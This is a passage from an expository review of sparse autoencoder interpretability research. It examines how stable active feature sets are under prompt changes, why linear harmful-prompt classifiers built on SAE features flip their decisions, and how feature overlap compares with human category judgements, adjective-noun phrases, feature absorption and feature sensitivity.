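Features selected for their consistency will look consistent on the variants used to select them, so Mei and Ma fixed the selected features and their directions, then checked them on held-out variants. The features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same pool of 400. The random-feature rate is well above 50% partly because a feature that is off in the original prompt can only rise. On held-out variants from a procedure not used in the selection, the selected features still moved as expected 89.4% of the time.

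MeanRSS is in the units of each SAE's activations, so Mei and Ma divided the six values for each SAE by their average before comparing SAEs. The results were 1.47 for irrelevant context, 1.34 for distractor context, 1.20 for metalinguistic wrappers, 1.16 for format wrappers, 0.53 for punctuation and 0.31 for word substitution. In all 27 SAEs, context and wrappers scored higher on average than the small edits. Word substitution also scored lowest under all 25 alternative ways of summarising and normalising the changes. These results don't remove the problem with the choice of token, because every score comes from the same position.

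RSS adds to overlap by showing which features keep changing and in which direction. Decreases made up 59% to 77% of the total movement in the selected features, depending on the kind of change. This may be because the original prompt's features weaken regardless of what text is added, while the features that switch on depend on the added text's content. The selected features also differed between kinds of change, with an average overlap of 0.35, so the results don't come from one fixed group of unstable features.

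However, MeanRSS can't replace overlap, because it covers at most 20 features, chosen for their large changes, and doesn't measure how much of the active set stayed the same.

### Blocking attention to the added text

The type of addition mattered most in Pythia-70M, the smallest model. At layer 3, the MeanRSS was 8.32 for irrelevant context, compared with 0.46 for metalinguistic wrappers and 0.32 for format wrappers.

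Text added before a prompt could affect a later token by shifting its position or by giving attention more material to draw on. Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added text and measured how much the token's representation still changed. The change fell to 5.5% of its original size for irrelevant context and 9.6% for distractor context (medians across the Pythia layers). Most of the original change therefore came from information that attention carried over from the added text, not from the shift in position.

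Attention normally works this way, so a low overlap here doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the original sentence. Mei and Ma report the blocking test only for Pythia, whose response pattern was unusual, so the proportions may differ in larger models.

### Why the size of a change predicts classifier errors poorly

A change in features affects a later computation only if that computation uses those features. Mei and Ma tested this with linear classifiers, which are simple enough to allow an exact calculation. Their 1,800 prompts, half harmful and half benign, came from the WildGuardMix dataset. For each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the SAE features of unaltered prompts. They then froze both classifiers and applied them to altered versions of the test prompts.

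The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.941 for Gemma and 0.919 for Llama on unaltered prompts, and it stayed above 0.90 under all six prompt changes. But 4.2% to 9.5% of individual decisions changed, depending on the model and the kind of prompt change.

Each classifier multiplies the rescaled activation aᵢ of every feature by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds the results:

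z(x) = Σ wᵢaᵢ(x) + b

It labels a prompt harmful if z exceeds a threshold t. With y = 1 for a harmful prompt and y = −1 for a benign one, the decision margin is m(x) = y(z(x) − t), which is positive when the decision is correct. If x and x′ are the vectors before and after the prompt change, the constants cancel and

m(x′) = m(x) + y Σ wᵢ(aᵢ(x′) − aᵢ(x))

The new margin is the original margin plus the sum of every feature's signed contribution. The decision becomes wrong when these contributions together lower the margin by more than its original value.

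The size of the feature change does not determine whether the classifier's decision changes. Suppose two features have weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If both rise by 4, their contributions are +2 and −2, and the score stays the same. If only the first feature falls by 1, a harmful prompt loses 0.5 of its margin. This smaller change reverses the decision if the original margin was 0.3, but not if it was 3. Many features also have a weight of zero, so changes in them don't affect the score. The Gemma classifier used only 415 of the 65,536 features in its SAE.

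In Gemma, context and wrappers reduced the margin for benign prompts more than the small edits did, but reduced it less for harmful prompts. They tended to push scores towards "harmful", which is the correct direction only for harmful prompts.

The size of the response predicted the lost margin poorly. In Llama, punctuation changes reduced the margin by 0.46 on average, while irrelevant context had no detectable average effect, even though punctuation changes had less than half the MeanRSS. Across individual cases, the correlation between MeanRSS and lost margin was 0.12 in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama. Plain distances between the feature vectors predicted it no better.

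Signed contributions did much better. Mei and Ma added them up on five variants of each prompt, and the total had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma and 0.90 in Llama with the loss on ten other variants. They then tried to predict which of the initially correct prompts the classifier would get wrong on at least two of those ten. The AUROCs for this prediction were:

| Information used | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
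|---|---|---|
| Original margin alone | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin and contributions of about 20 RSS features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin and all signed contributions | 0.965 | 0.964 |

Much of the method's success comes from knowing the original margin, which is how close the prompt already was to the threshold. The method also needs the correct label for each prompt and measurements from similar variants, so it is better suited to explaining errors than to catching them as they happen. By comparison, checking the 20% of Gemma cases with the highest MeanRSS would have found 18.8% of the errors, about as many as checking a random 20%.

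Many of the features that RSS selects still contribute to the classifier's errors. Restoring them to their original values reversed about 72% of the errors on altered prompts in each model. MeanRSS fails as a predictor because it discards the weights, the directions and the starting margin.

### What happens to the model's own answers

Mei and Ma didn't test whether the language models answered differently. They restored features only in the input to classifiers that were separate from the models. The exact sum also doesn't apply to the models' own outputs, because the layers after the measured one are not linear. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed various combinations of features and measured the effect on the output. Adding up the effects of individual features often approximated the combined effect well, but it left some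 variation unexplained in all 57 settings they tried.

Other work shows that a model's representation can change without its answer changing. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that small formatting changes strongly affected the cosine similarity between final-token vectors, and cautions that a model with robust outputs need not have a robust residual stream. But *Brittlebench* (2026) found that adding more typos, paraphrasing or padding worsened models' performance, so edits that preserve the task can also affect the answers. To connect these results, researchers would have to check whether the prompts with the lowest overlap are also the ones whose answers change.

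### Classifiers that were insensitive to the template

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found much more stability in an earlier study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They trained classifiers on activations from Google's Gemma 2 to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Classifiers that used the whole residual-stream vector at the last token reached about 90% accuracy, while the best single SAE features reached about 80%.

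Heindrich and colleagues then tried five new templates for the same passages and questions. The default template asked the model to answer a question given a passage. One variation asked it to "Consider the following excerpt and respond to the inquiry" and relabelled the two parts "Excerpt" and "Inquiry". Neither kind of classifier was sensitive to these variations.

This is compatible with the large changes in active sets that Mei and Ma found, because Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy, not overlap. A linear classifier on the residual stream depends on one direction, so a displacement of any size at right angles to that direction leaves its score unchanged. A classifier that uses one feature is unaffected by changes in all the others. In the template test, this classifier also used the feature's value before the activation function, so a small drop below the threshold could not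 turn the value into zero. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual decisions change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

The templates also made only mild changes. Each kept the passage first and the question last, and most of the new wording came before the passage, far from the measured token. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes in a similar task with 16 models. Its classifiers used the last token to predict whether a set of documents was sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. Accuracy was largely stable when a few words of the prompt changed, but it dropped when the question was moved in front of the documents. Wrapping the prompt in a different style also affected the smaller base models (those without instruction training) more than the larger models.

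## Texts grouped by shared active features, and human judgements of similarity

The experiments so far compared a text with an altered copy of itself. If shared features reflect shared meaning, grouping texts by those features should also bring together texts that different people wrote about similar things. Bolik and colleagues looked for such groups in ordinary text, then tested whether the words with the most similar sets of active features are the ones people consider most alike.

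### Matching the tokens of two texts

Bolik and colleagues took 30,000 snippets from The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They cut each snippet to 100 characters, put "Fact: " in front and ran it through Gemma-3-270M, the smallest Gemma 3 model. They then used an SAE with about 16,000 features to find which features were active for each token at layer 9.

They could have merged the active sets of all the tokens in a snippet, but the merged sets would have been very large and would have hidden which tokens made two snippets similar. They matched individual tokens instead. Write A(u, t) for the active set of token t in text u. If u has T tokens, its score against text v is

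S(u, v) = (1/T) Σₜ maxₗ |A(u, t) ∩ A(v, l)|

S(u, v) is the average, over the tokens in u, of the largest number of active features each token shares with any single token in v. S(u, v) and S(v, u) usually differ, so the final score is their average.

The table gives invented counts of shared active features for the texts "Leaders met Friday" and "Ministers gathered together", with each word treated as one token.

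| | Ministers | gathered | together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| met | 10 | 26 | 22 |
| Friday | 9 | 7 | 10 |

The highest counts in the rows are 30, 26 and 10, so the first text scores 22 against the second. The highest counts in the columns are 30, 26 and 22, so the second scores 26 against the first. The final score is 24. Two tokens can have the same partner, as "gathered" and "together" do here, and token order doesn't affect the matching.

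A snippet's active-feature neighbourhood contains every snippet whose score against it meets a chosen threshold. Bolik and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for their published examples, so the two texts above score slightly too low to be neighbours. They also built a browser that highlights the tokens with the most shared features.

### What the neighbourhoods contain

Bolik and colleagues describe four neighbourhoods.

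| Common theme | Example of the content | Tokens that shared the most features |
|---|---|---|
| Political conferences | Summits of NATO and the United Nations | Often the host city or organisation |
| Mathematical exercises | "Suppose 4*d - 79 = -5*i" | Individual digits |
| News about Donald Trump | Officials defending an executive order | Often the verb |
| Lists of things with the same name | "Carry On may refer to" | The names, which differ in every snippet |

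The last row is the best evidence that the score captures more than repeated words. All of its snippets contain "may refer to", yet they shared more features on the names than on that phrase. The mathematical exercises are weaker evidence because they repeat digits, and many features depend strongly on the token itself.

The themes are also looser than their names suggest. The neighbourhood for political conferences includes a panel on natural beauty and a report about cancer researchers in New York. The one about Trump includes texts in which officials defend him and texts in which lawmakers criticise him, which share a topic but make different claims.

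Format may also explain some of the grouping. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that tend to occur in the same documents of The Pile. Question-and-answer features often occurred with software features in StackExchange-style discussions. Biographical features occurred with features for category labels because both appear in Wikipedia articles. Exercises and lists of names have equally recognisable layouts, so format could group their snippets too.

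Bolik and colleagues judged the neighbourhoods by reading them. They say they drew their examples at random, which partly guards against showing only the best ones. But they did not have people rate the neighbourhoods without knowing how they were made, or compare them with neighbourhoods based on cosine similarity or shared words. The examples therefore show that feature overlap can find related texts, but not whether it does so better than a simpler method.

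The score also fails to adjust for how many features are active on each token, so tokens with more active features reach the threshold more easily. The SAE came from a group with an average L0 between about 60 and 150. If two tokens have 60 active features each and share 25, their Jaccard overlap is 25/95, or 0.26. If they have 150 each, the same 25 shared features give an overlap of only 0.09. A snippet's score against itself equals the average number of active features on its tokens, so a snippet that averaged 20 would not be in its own neighbourhood. Replacing the count with the Jaccard overlap of each pair of tokens would largely remove this problem.

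### Human categories as a test

The test against human judgements follows *From Tokens to Thoughts* by Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), who digitised data from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing. People rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

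Shani and colleagues compared these data with the internal vectors of more than 40 models. The models separated the categories fairly well but mostly failed to reproduce the typicality ratings. Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with active sets to test whether features would do better. They used eight models, from Gemma-3-270M to Gemma-3-27B, and 35 sets of SAEs.

They put each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." and measured only the word's own tokens. For every pair of items, they then computed the cosine similarity of the residual-stream vectors and the Jaccard overlap of the active sets. Subtracting either similarity from 1 gives a distance.

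They formed groups with K-medoids, which picks K items as centres, assigns every other item to the nearest centre and adjusts the centres to make the total distance small. They set K to the number of human categories. Shani and colleagues had used k-means, which takes the average of each group's vectors as its centre. K-medoids needs only the distances between items, so it works for sets as well as vectors.

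Both studies measured how well the groups matched the human categories with adjusted mutual information (AMI). In the form that Bolik and colleagues give, it is

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H₁, H₂) − E)

I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing an item's group reduces uncertainty about its human category. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the human categories and of the model's groups, computed from the share of items in each. E is the average mutual information when items are randomly assigned to groups of the same sizes. An AMI of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

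Suppose the items are robin, hawk, chair and table, which can be divided into two pairs in three ways. The correct division has a mutual information of 1 bit and the other two have 0, so E is 1/3. Both entropies are 1 bit, so the correct division has an AMI of (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1, and a wrong one has (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5. Without the correction, random guessing would average 1/3 instead of 0.

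### Active sets did not recover the categories better

The AMI generally rose with depth. The table gives each measure's highest value across layers, with a range where Bolik and colleagues tried several sets of SAEs.

| Model | Cosine similarity of vectors | Jaccard overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.471 | 0.379 to 0.463 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.488 | 0.391 to 0.470 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.438 | 0.367 to 0.466 |
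| Gemma-3-12B | 0.441 | 0.357 to 0.461 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.397 | 0.271 to 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217 to 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.429 | 0.295 to 0.297 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Jaccard overlap scored higher than cosine similarity with only 4 of the 35 sets of SAEs, all in the three largest Gemma models, and by just 0.02 to 0.05. Bolik and colleagues give no margins of error, and trying six sets of SAEs per Gemma model gave Jaccard overlap more chances to score higher. Cosine similarity led by much wider margins for Llama and GPT-2. Overall, replacing the vector with its active features lost some information about the categories.

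All four exceptions used the SAEs with the highest L0. In all five Gemma models and at both dictionary widths, these SAEs gave a higher AMI than the sparser ones. This may be because overlap is a coarse measure when the sets are small. With 15 active features per word, many pairs of words will share the same small number of features, whereas sets of 100 allow finer distinctions. Better reconstruction may also have helped. The low scores of 0.271 and 0.275 for Gemma-3-27B came from SAEs that were available at only some layers, which left fewer layers where a high peak could occur.

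Context made a large difference to both measures. For the input embeddings, which have no context, cosine similarity gave an AMI between 0.06 and 0.12, and the overlap of active sets stayed below 0.10. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for input embeddings in their main text, but their detailed table contains no value above 0.29. Most of the table's values for large models are below 0.15, which fits the results of Bolik and colleagues.

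### Typicality rankings were close to unrelated

For typicality, Bolik and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how similar each was to the category's name, for example how similar "robin" and "penguin" were to "bird". They compared this ranking with the human ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The correlations between active-set overlap and human typicality fluctuated around zero for most categories, across models, layers and types of SAE. Cosine similarity between the dense vectors did no better. Shani and colleagues had also found weak correlations, such as 0.12 to 0.16 for the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-70B. Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method of representing words as vectors, reached 0.35 to 0.44.

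The sign of these correlations is somewhat unclear in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. According to the captions, a higher human score means a less typical item, so a positive correlation would mean disagreement, but the main text treats positive correlations as agreement. This uncertainty matters for Word2Vec, but a correlation near zero is weak under either reading.

Active-set overlap agreed much better with the model's own cosine similarities than with human judgements. At the same layer, the rankings by overlap and by cosine similarity had a strong but imperfect positive correlation. Some agreement is unavoidable because the SAE computes the active set from the same vector. The active set could only make information already in that vector easier to see, and in this test it did not do so for the human similarity ranking.

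Agreement with the model's input embeddings was less consistent. It was mostly positive but fluctuated around zero in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. So the active sets do not reproduce every similarity in the model.

### Is typicality a fair test of meaning?

Matching human typicality judgements is a demanding test, and arguably the wrong one for a measure of preserved meaning. People rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, though both are equally birds, and a measure could recognise every faithful paraphrase without reproducing that ranking.

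Typicality can also vary while meaning stays the same. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues compared human data from the United States, France, Portugal, Germany and Spain in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*. People in each country had listed examples of categories such as fruits and sports, and an example counted as more typical if more people named it. The average correlation between two languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. For vegetables, the median was only 0.145, even though the words for "vegetable" are ordinary translations of one another. Some of the variation comes from differences in method, since the Portuguese data came from children, but diet and surroundings probably matter too.

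The method used to measure typicality also affects the result. Gupta and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate the typicality of each example from 1 to 10. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the English data and 0.74 with the French. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used a less direct method, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one of which has a more typical example. Llama-3.1-70B favoured the more typical example more often when the difference in typicality was large. Both studies used different models and data from Bolik and colleagues, but their results suggest that a model can have information about typicality that a comparison of two word vectors misses.

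Bolik and colleagues' prompts did little to make the model use such information. People rating a squash as a fruit know the category, but the model's input was only "This is a squash", which could equally refer to a vegetable or a drink. Merging the sets of active features from an item's tokens also puts longer items at a disadvantage. If "bird" has 80 active features and a three-token item has 240, the overlap can't exceed 1/3, however closely related the two are. Averaging the vectors for cosine similarity avoids this limit.

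None of this is a defence of active sets in particular, because cosine similarity was tested in nearly the same way. The category results are the fairer comparison, since most people agree that robins and hawks belong together, and the features had no general advantage there either. Direct human ratings of similarity would be a more direct test still. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared vectors from LLaMA3-70B with such ratings for pairs of words, but did not test active sets.

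### What a neighbourhood can still be used for

A neighbourhood is still useful for exploring a large collection of text, where a person can read the results and discard the poor ones. Jiang and colleagues represented each document by its strongest activation of each feature, then grouped documents by the Jaccard overlap of the features present. Before grouping, a user can keep only the features whose labels relate to a chosen property, such as tone or style of reasoning. An ordinary distance doesn't allow this choice. Whether two texts are similar in tone is easier to answer and to check than whether they are similar overall.

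Jiang and colleagues used features to find known differences between collections of text, with some success. They compared film descriptions from different genres and asked GPT-5 to score how well the five features that differed most between genres matched the true difference (1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated). The average score was 0.75 for the film descriptions and 0.8 for a set of answers written in different tones. Features can therefore help identify a broad property of many documents, even if the features active in a single text are a poor guide to its exact claim.

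Neighbourhoods could also provide a baseline for prompt changes. A researcher could count how many of 30,000 other texts share more active features with a prompt than its paraphrase does. If none did, the paraphrase would be at least as close to the original as any other text in the collection, but a version with one added "not" might well pass the same test.

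## A noun with adjectives added

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if SAE features correspond to separate concepts, the word "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel" should keep the features it had in "This is a shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues call this expectation the union of properties, because the active set for "yellow shovel" should be roughly the union of the noun's features and the adjective's. They tested it after finding that active sets matched human categories and typicality ratings no better than dense vectors did.

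An adjective adds to what the sentence claims without removing the original claim. Under the union expectation, the newly active fraction can therefore be large, but the lost fraction should be close to zero.

### A toy model with known directions

Nobody has a full list of the concepts that a real model represents, so Bolik and colleagues first built artificial vectors from known directions. Their smallest version used 50-dimensional vectors and 10 to 100 directions, which they made as close to perpendicular as they could. Each direction had a 20% chance of being present in a vector, independently of the others, and the vector was the sum of the directions present. They trained SAEs with ReLU on 15 million of these vectors.

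They then gave each SAE two directions separately, hᵢ and hⱼ, followed by their sum. Write Sᵢ, Sⱼ and Sᵢⱼ for the three active sets, and U = Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ for the set expected for the sum. Besides the Jaccard overlap of Sᵢⱼ and U, they calculated

recall = |Sᵢⱼ ∩ U| / |U|

precision = |Sᵢⱼ ∩ U| / |Sᵢⱼ|

Recall falls when expected features are missing, and precision falls when unexpected ones appear. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active for hᵢ, feature 3 for hⱼ, and features 1, 3 and 4 for the sum. Feature 2 is missing and feature 4 is unexpected, so recall and precision are both 2/3 and the overlap is 2/4.

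In this version, all three scores were typically between 0.8 and 1.0. Narrow SAEs trained on 10 directions showed the clearest failures, with lower recall but precision still close to 1. Adding a second direction switched some features off without switching unexpected ones on.

An SAE with fewer features than directions can't give every direction its own feature, so one feature may respond positively to one direction and negatively to another. If its pre-activation is 0.5 for the first direction alone and the second contributes −0.6, the feature is active for the first direction alone but inactive when both are present.

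Bolik and colleagues suggest that such mixtures come from feature hedging, a problem identified in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). An SAE without room for two concepts can reduce its average reconstruction error by mixing part of one into the feature for the other. That part is negative if the concepts tend not to occur together. But hedging requires the concepts to be correlated. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a single-feature SAE on two independent concepts, the feature represented only one of them, and some of the other appeared only in the decoder's constant. The directions in the toy model were also independent, so hedging doesn't obviously explain the failures there.

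In a larger version, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 directions, very narrow SAEs scored poorly. Scores improved sharply when the SAE had about as many features as there were directions. With 5,000 directions, some SAEs did well with fewer features than directions, which is encouraging because real models probably represent more concepts than an SAE has features. However, training vectors in this version contained 1,000 directions on average, while test vectors contained only one or two, though Bolik and colleagues found similar results when they varied how often directions occurred in the small version.

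Bolik and colleagues also tried directions taken from a real SAE for Gemma-3-270M. The scores were worst at a width of around 200 and recovered in wider SAEs, but some extremely narrow SAEs also scored well. They suspect that these narrow SAEs responded to many different inputs in the same way. An SAE that activated the same three features for every input would get a perfect score on all three measures, even though it could not distinguish one input from another.

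### How many of the noun's features disappeared

For the experiment on real models, Bolik and colleagues compiled 200 chains by hand. Each chain began with a noun and added up to five adjectives, typically for properties such as colour, size or condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a {phrase}." and recorded the active set at the noun's own tokens. They used the same eight models as the category test. The SAEs for the five Gemma models came from the collection that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

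The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its original features. The loss grew by roughly 20 percentage points as more adjectives were added, though more slowly after the second. It was often larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the features.

The first adjective usually had the largest effect, even when Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one just before it. They suggest that the model may represent a bare noun differently from a noun with a description, so that further adjectives make less difference.

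If the number of active features stayed the same, losses of 20% and 60% would correspond to Jaccard overlaps of 0.67 and 0.25. But Bolik and colleagues report only the noun's lost features, not whether features for "yellow" appeared, so the half of the union expectation that says the adjective adds its own features remains untested on real models. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 could not have met the union expectation, since they must drop a feature for each one they gain.

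The features active on "shovel" also need not all be about shovels. Some may respond to a noun that directly follows "a", or help predict the next word. These could switch off when "yellow" comes before the noun without any loss of information about the shovel. A breakdown of the lost features by what they respond to would help, but Bolik and colleagues don't give one.

They checked how well automatic descriptions fit the lost features, using a procedure from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Its predictions were usually slightly less accurate for lost features than for surviving ones, but the difference was often within the margin of error.

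### What on and off conceal

Bolik and colleagues next checked whether the lost features had been active at earlier layers on the same prompt. They took the SAE from the layer where a feature was missing and applied it to the vectors from earlier layers. Roughly 60% of the features lost in the middle layers of Gemma-3-270M had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in the early layers, partly because there were fewer previous layers to search, and it fell again in the later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed near 40% throughout.

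Bolik and colleagues infer that the model still uses many of these features, and that the SAE misses them because it reads only one point in the computation. The evidence doesn't fully support this. A feature's activity at layer 5 does not show that layer 12 uses the same information. The SAE was also applied to layers other than the one it was trained on, and they don't report how often it would detect an arbitrary feature there.

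They then classified the lost features' pre-activations as near zero if they lay between −θ and θ, and negative if they were below −θ. For JumpReLU SAEs, θ is the feature's learned threshold. The table shows this for an invented feature with a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.3 on the bare noun.

| Pre-activation after adding the adjective | Active? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Yes | |
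| 0.95 | No | Near zero |
| 0.05 | No | Near zero |
| −0.9 | No | Near zero |
| −4 | No | Negative |

The last four rows are identical in the active set, so it can't be used to distinguish a feature that has weakened slightly from one that the adjective has pushed strongly in the opposite direction.

In Gemma-3-270M, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun, and few were negative, so the adjective rarely suppressed them strongly. The near-zero category includes every inactive feature with a pre-activation from −θ up to the JumpReLU threshold θ, so many of these features may have been well below the threshold. A feature at 0.95 may still reflect the presence of its concept, but one at 0.05 probably doesn't.

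The width of the near-zero category may also explain why Mistral-7B and GPT-2 looked different. For SAEs without learned thresholds, Bolik and colleagues set θ to 0.1. Almost all of the lost features in Mistral-7B were negative, which they interpret as stronger removal. But Mistral-7B's SAEs use ReLU, so an inactive feature counts as near zero only if its pre-activation is between −0.1 and 0, and a modest drop could easily put it below that range. In GPT-2, few lost features were near zero or negative. This makes sense for TopK, which can drop a feature even when its pre-activation is well above 0.1.

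The lost features that had not been active earlier showed no single pattern. Most did not stay near zero or stay negative throughout the preceding layers.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role, and the general feature stays off where it should be on. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

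The "short" feature's direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the one in the main S feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of S information to the vector. Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's answer about the word's first letter. Removing the S component from the feature's direction eliminated this effect.

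SAE training encourages absorption because it rewards sparsity. An SAE could represent "short" with two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. It can get the same reconstruction with one active feature by building the letter's direction into the word's feature. In a toy model, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that an SAE recovered four independent concepts perfectly. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. Bolik and colleagues' toy model used only independent directions, so we should not expect it to reveal absorption.

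For the shovel, a feature for coloured tools might activate in place of a more general one for tools. An SAE can also merge concepts that don't imply each other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for the colour and the shape.

Bolik and colleagues argue that absorption can't be the main cause because Matryoshka SAEs lost features to a similar extent. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the vector without the larger ones. The smallest dictionary has to represent general concepts by itself, so a gap in a general feature would increase its reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in these SAEs than in standard ones. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms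 that Google used a version of this training for the Gemma 3 SAEs. If absorption caused most of the loss, the Gemma 3 SAEs should presumably have lost fewer features.

This comparison is weak because all the Gemma 3 SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, while those for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral were not. The model and the type of SAE changed together, so a difference between the models could have hidden a benefit of Matryoshka training. A fair comparison would use both types on the same model, as Bussmann and colleagues did with Gemma-2-2B when they measured absorption.

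Matryoshka training may also reduce absorption while increasing hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* reports that the small inner dictionaries hedge more because they behave like narrow SAEs. The total loss could therefore stay about the same.

There is a better reason to doubt that absorption explains most of the loss. In *A is for Absorption*, the features that took over were often tied to a particular token. The token "shovel" is the same with and without the adjective, so a feature tied to it would probably be active in both cases. The 200 chains also contain 1,000 phrases with adjectives, and a dictionary of 16,000 features is unlikely to have a specific feature for many of them. Absorption by broader features, such as one for coloured objects, is still possible.

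### Interference between feature directions

A second possible cause is interference. Because the feature directions aren't all perpendicular, adding one concept can disturb the reading of another. Let eᵢ be the encoder row for feature i and dⱼ the decoder direction for feature j. If the adjective adds an amount α of dⱼ to the vector, the pre-activation of feature i changes by

α (eᵢ · dⱼ)

Suppose feature i has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.2. Adding 5 units of a direction dⱼ with eᵢ · dⱼ = −0.05 lowers the pre-activation to 0.95, so the feature switches off. The vector still contains everything it did before, but the SAE no longer detects feature i in it.

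Bolik and colleagues simulated interference by adding random feature directions to the bare noun's vector. They multiplied each direction by a random amount, summed as many as 2,000 of them, and rescaled the sum to the length of the original vector before adding it. In separate runs, the random amounts were all positive, all negative, or a mix.

In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts switched off about as many features at some layers as real adjectives did, while adding negative or mixed amounts had little effect. But the simulated losses were largest in the early and middle layers, while the real losses tended to grow with depth. In the other three models, all three kinds of addition caused large losses, even though real adjectives had similar effects in all the models. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference probably contributes to the loss but isn't enough to explain it.

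The simulation was too unlike a real adjective to support much more than that. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* gives target L0 values of 10 to 150 for the SAEs in the collection, so an adjective is unlikely to add close to the 1,500 directions that Bolik and colleagues used for their comparison across layers. When that many directions are added with positive weights, what they have in common builds up while their differences partly cancel, so the simulation may mostly have tested the effect of moving the vector along their average direction. Bolik and colleagues also made the addition as long as the original vector but didn't report how far a real adjective moves it.

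A more direct test would use the reconstruction error. If interference has switched off a feature whose component is still in the vector, that component should show up in the error, as it did in the first example with three features. If the component is gone, the error should contain little of it. This test needs only the vectors for "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and no random directions.

### Missing ratings and a missing control

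Bolik and colleagues describe their result as "a substantial mismatch between human judgements of conceptual change" and changes in the active set, but they report no human ratings of the adjective chains. They rely instead on their own premise that a shovel doesn't become less of a shovel by being yellow.

That premise is reasonable for colours but less certain for adjectives of condition, since people might think that a badly broken shovel has lost something essential. Ratings of how much each adjective changes people's idea of the object would also let researchers check whether adjectives with higher ratings switch off more features. The high average loss doesn't show whether they do, because the loss could still vary with the ratings from one adjective to the next.

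The experiment also lacked a control sentence with a meaningless word, such as "This is a blick shovel". Any word placed before "shovel" changes the noun's position and context, even if it doesn't describe the shovel. If "blick" switched off as many features as "yellow", the lost features would be little evidence of how the model combines a property with an object.

Mei and Ma's results make this a serious possibility. When they put an irrelevant sentence in front of their prompts, 47% of the features at a later token switched off, which is within the range Bolik and colleagues found for adjectives. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, SAEs and amounts of added text differed. Still, a feature can evidently switch off even when the object described doesn't change.

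## Whether individual features survive a paraphrase

An overlap score counts every feature that switches off as a change in the representation. This makes sense only if a concept's feature is active on nearly every text that expresses the concept. If features miss a tenth of such texts at random, a faithful paraphrase will appear to move the representation even though it expresses the same concepts.

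If the number of active features stays the same and each feature has a 90% chance of staying active under a faithful paraphrase, the overlap is about 0.82. With a 75% chance, it is 0.60. A chance of about 77% would therefore produce the 0.63 that Karne found for English paraphrases, even if every paraphrase were perfectly faithful.

Researchers call this reliability feature sensitivity. Two studies have measured it, in different ways.

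### Writing new texts for each feature

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that already activate it. They measured it in three steps:

1. Search two million tokens of ordinary text for 15 short passages that activate the feature. Ten of these are the passages with the highest activations.
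2. Give the passages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for ten new passages that share whatever the examples have in common.
3. Run the new passages through the model and count the share that activate the feature.

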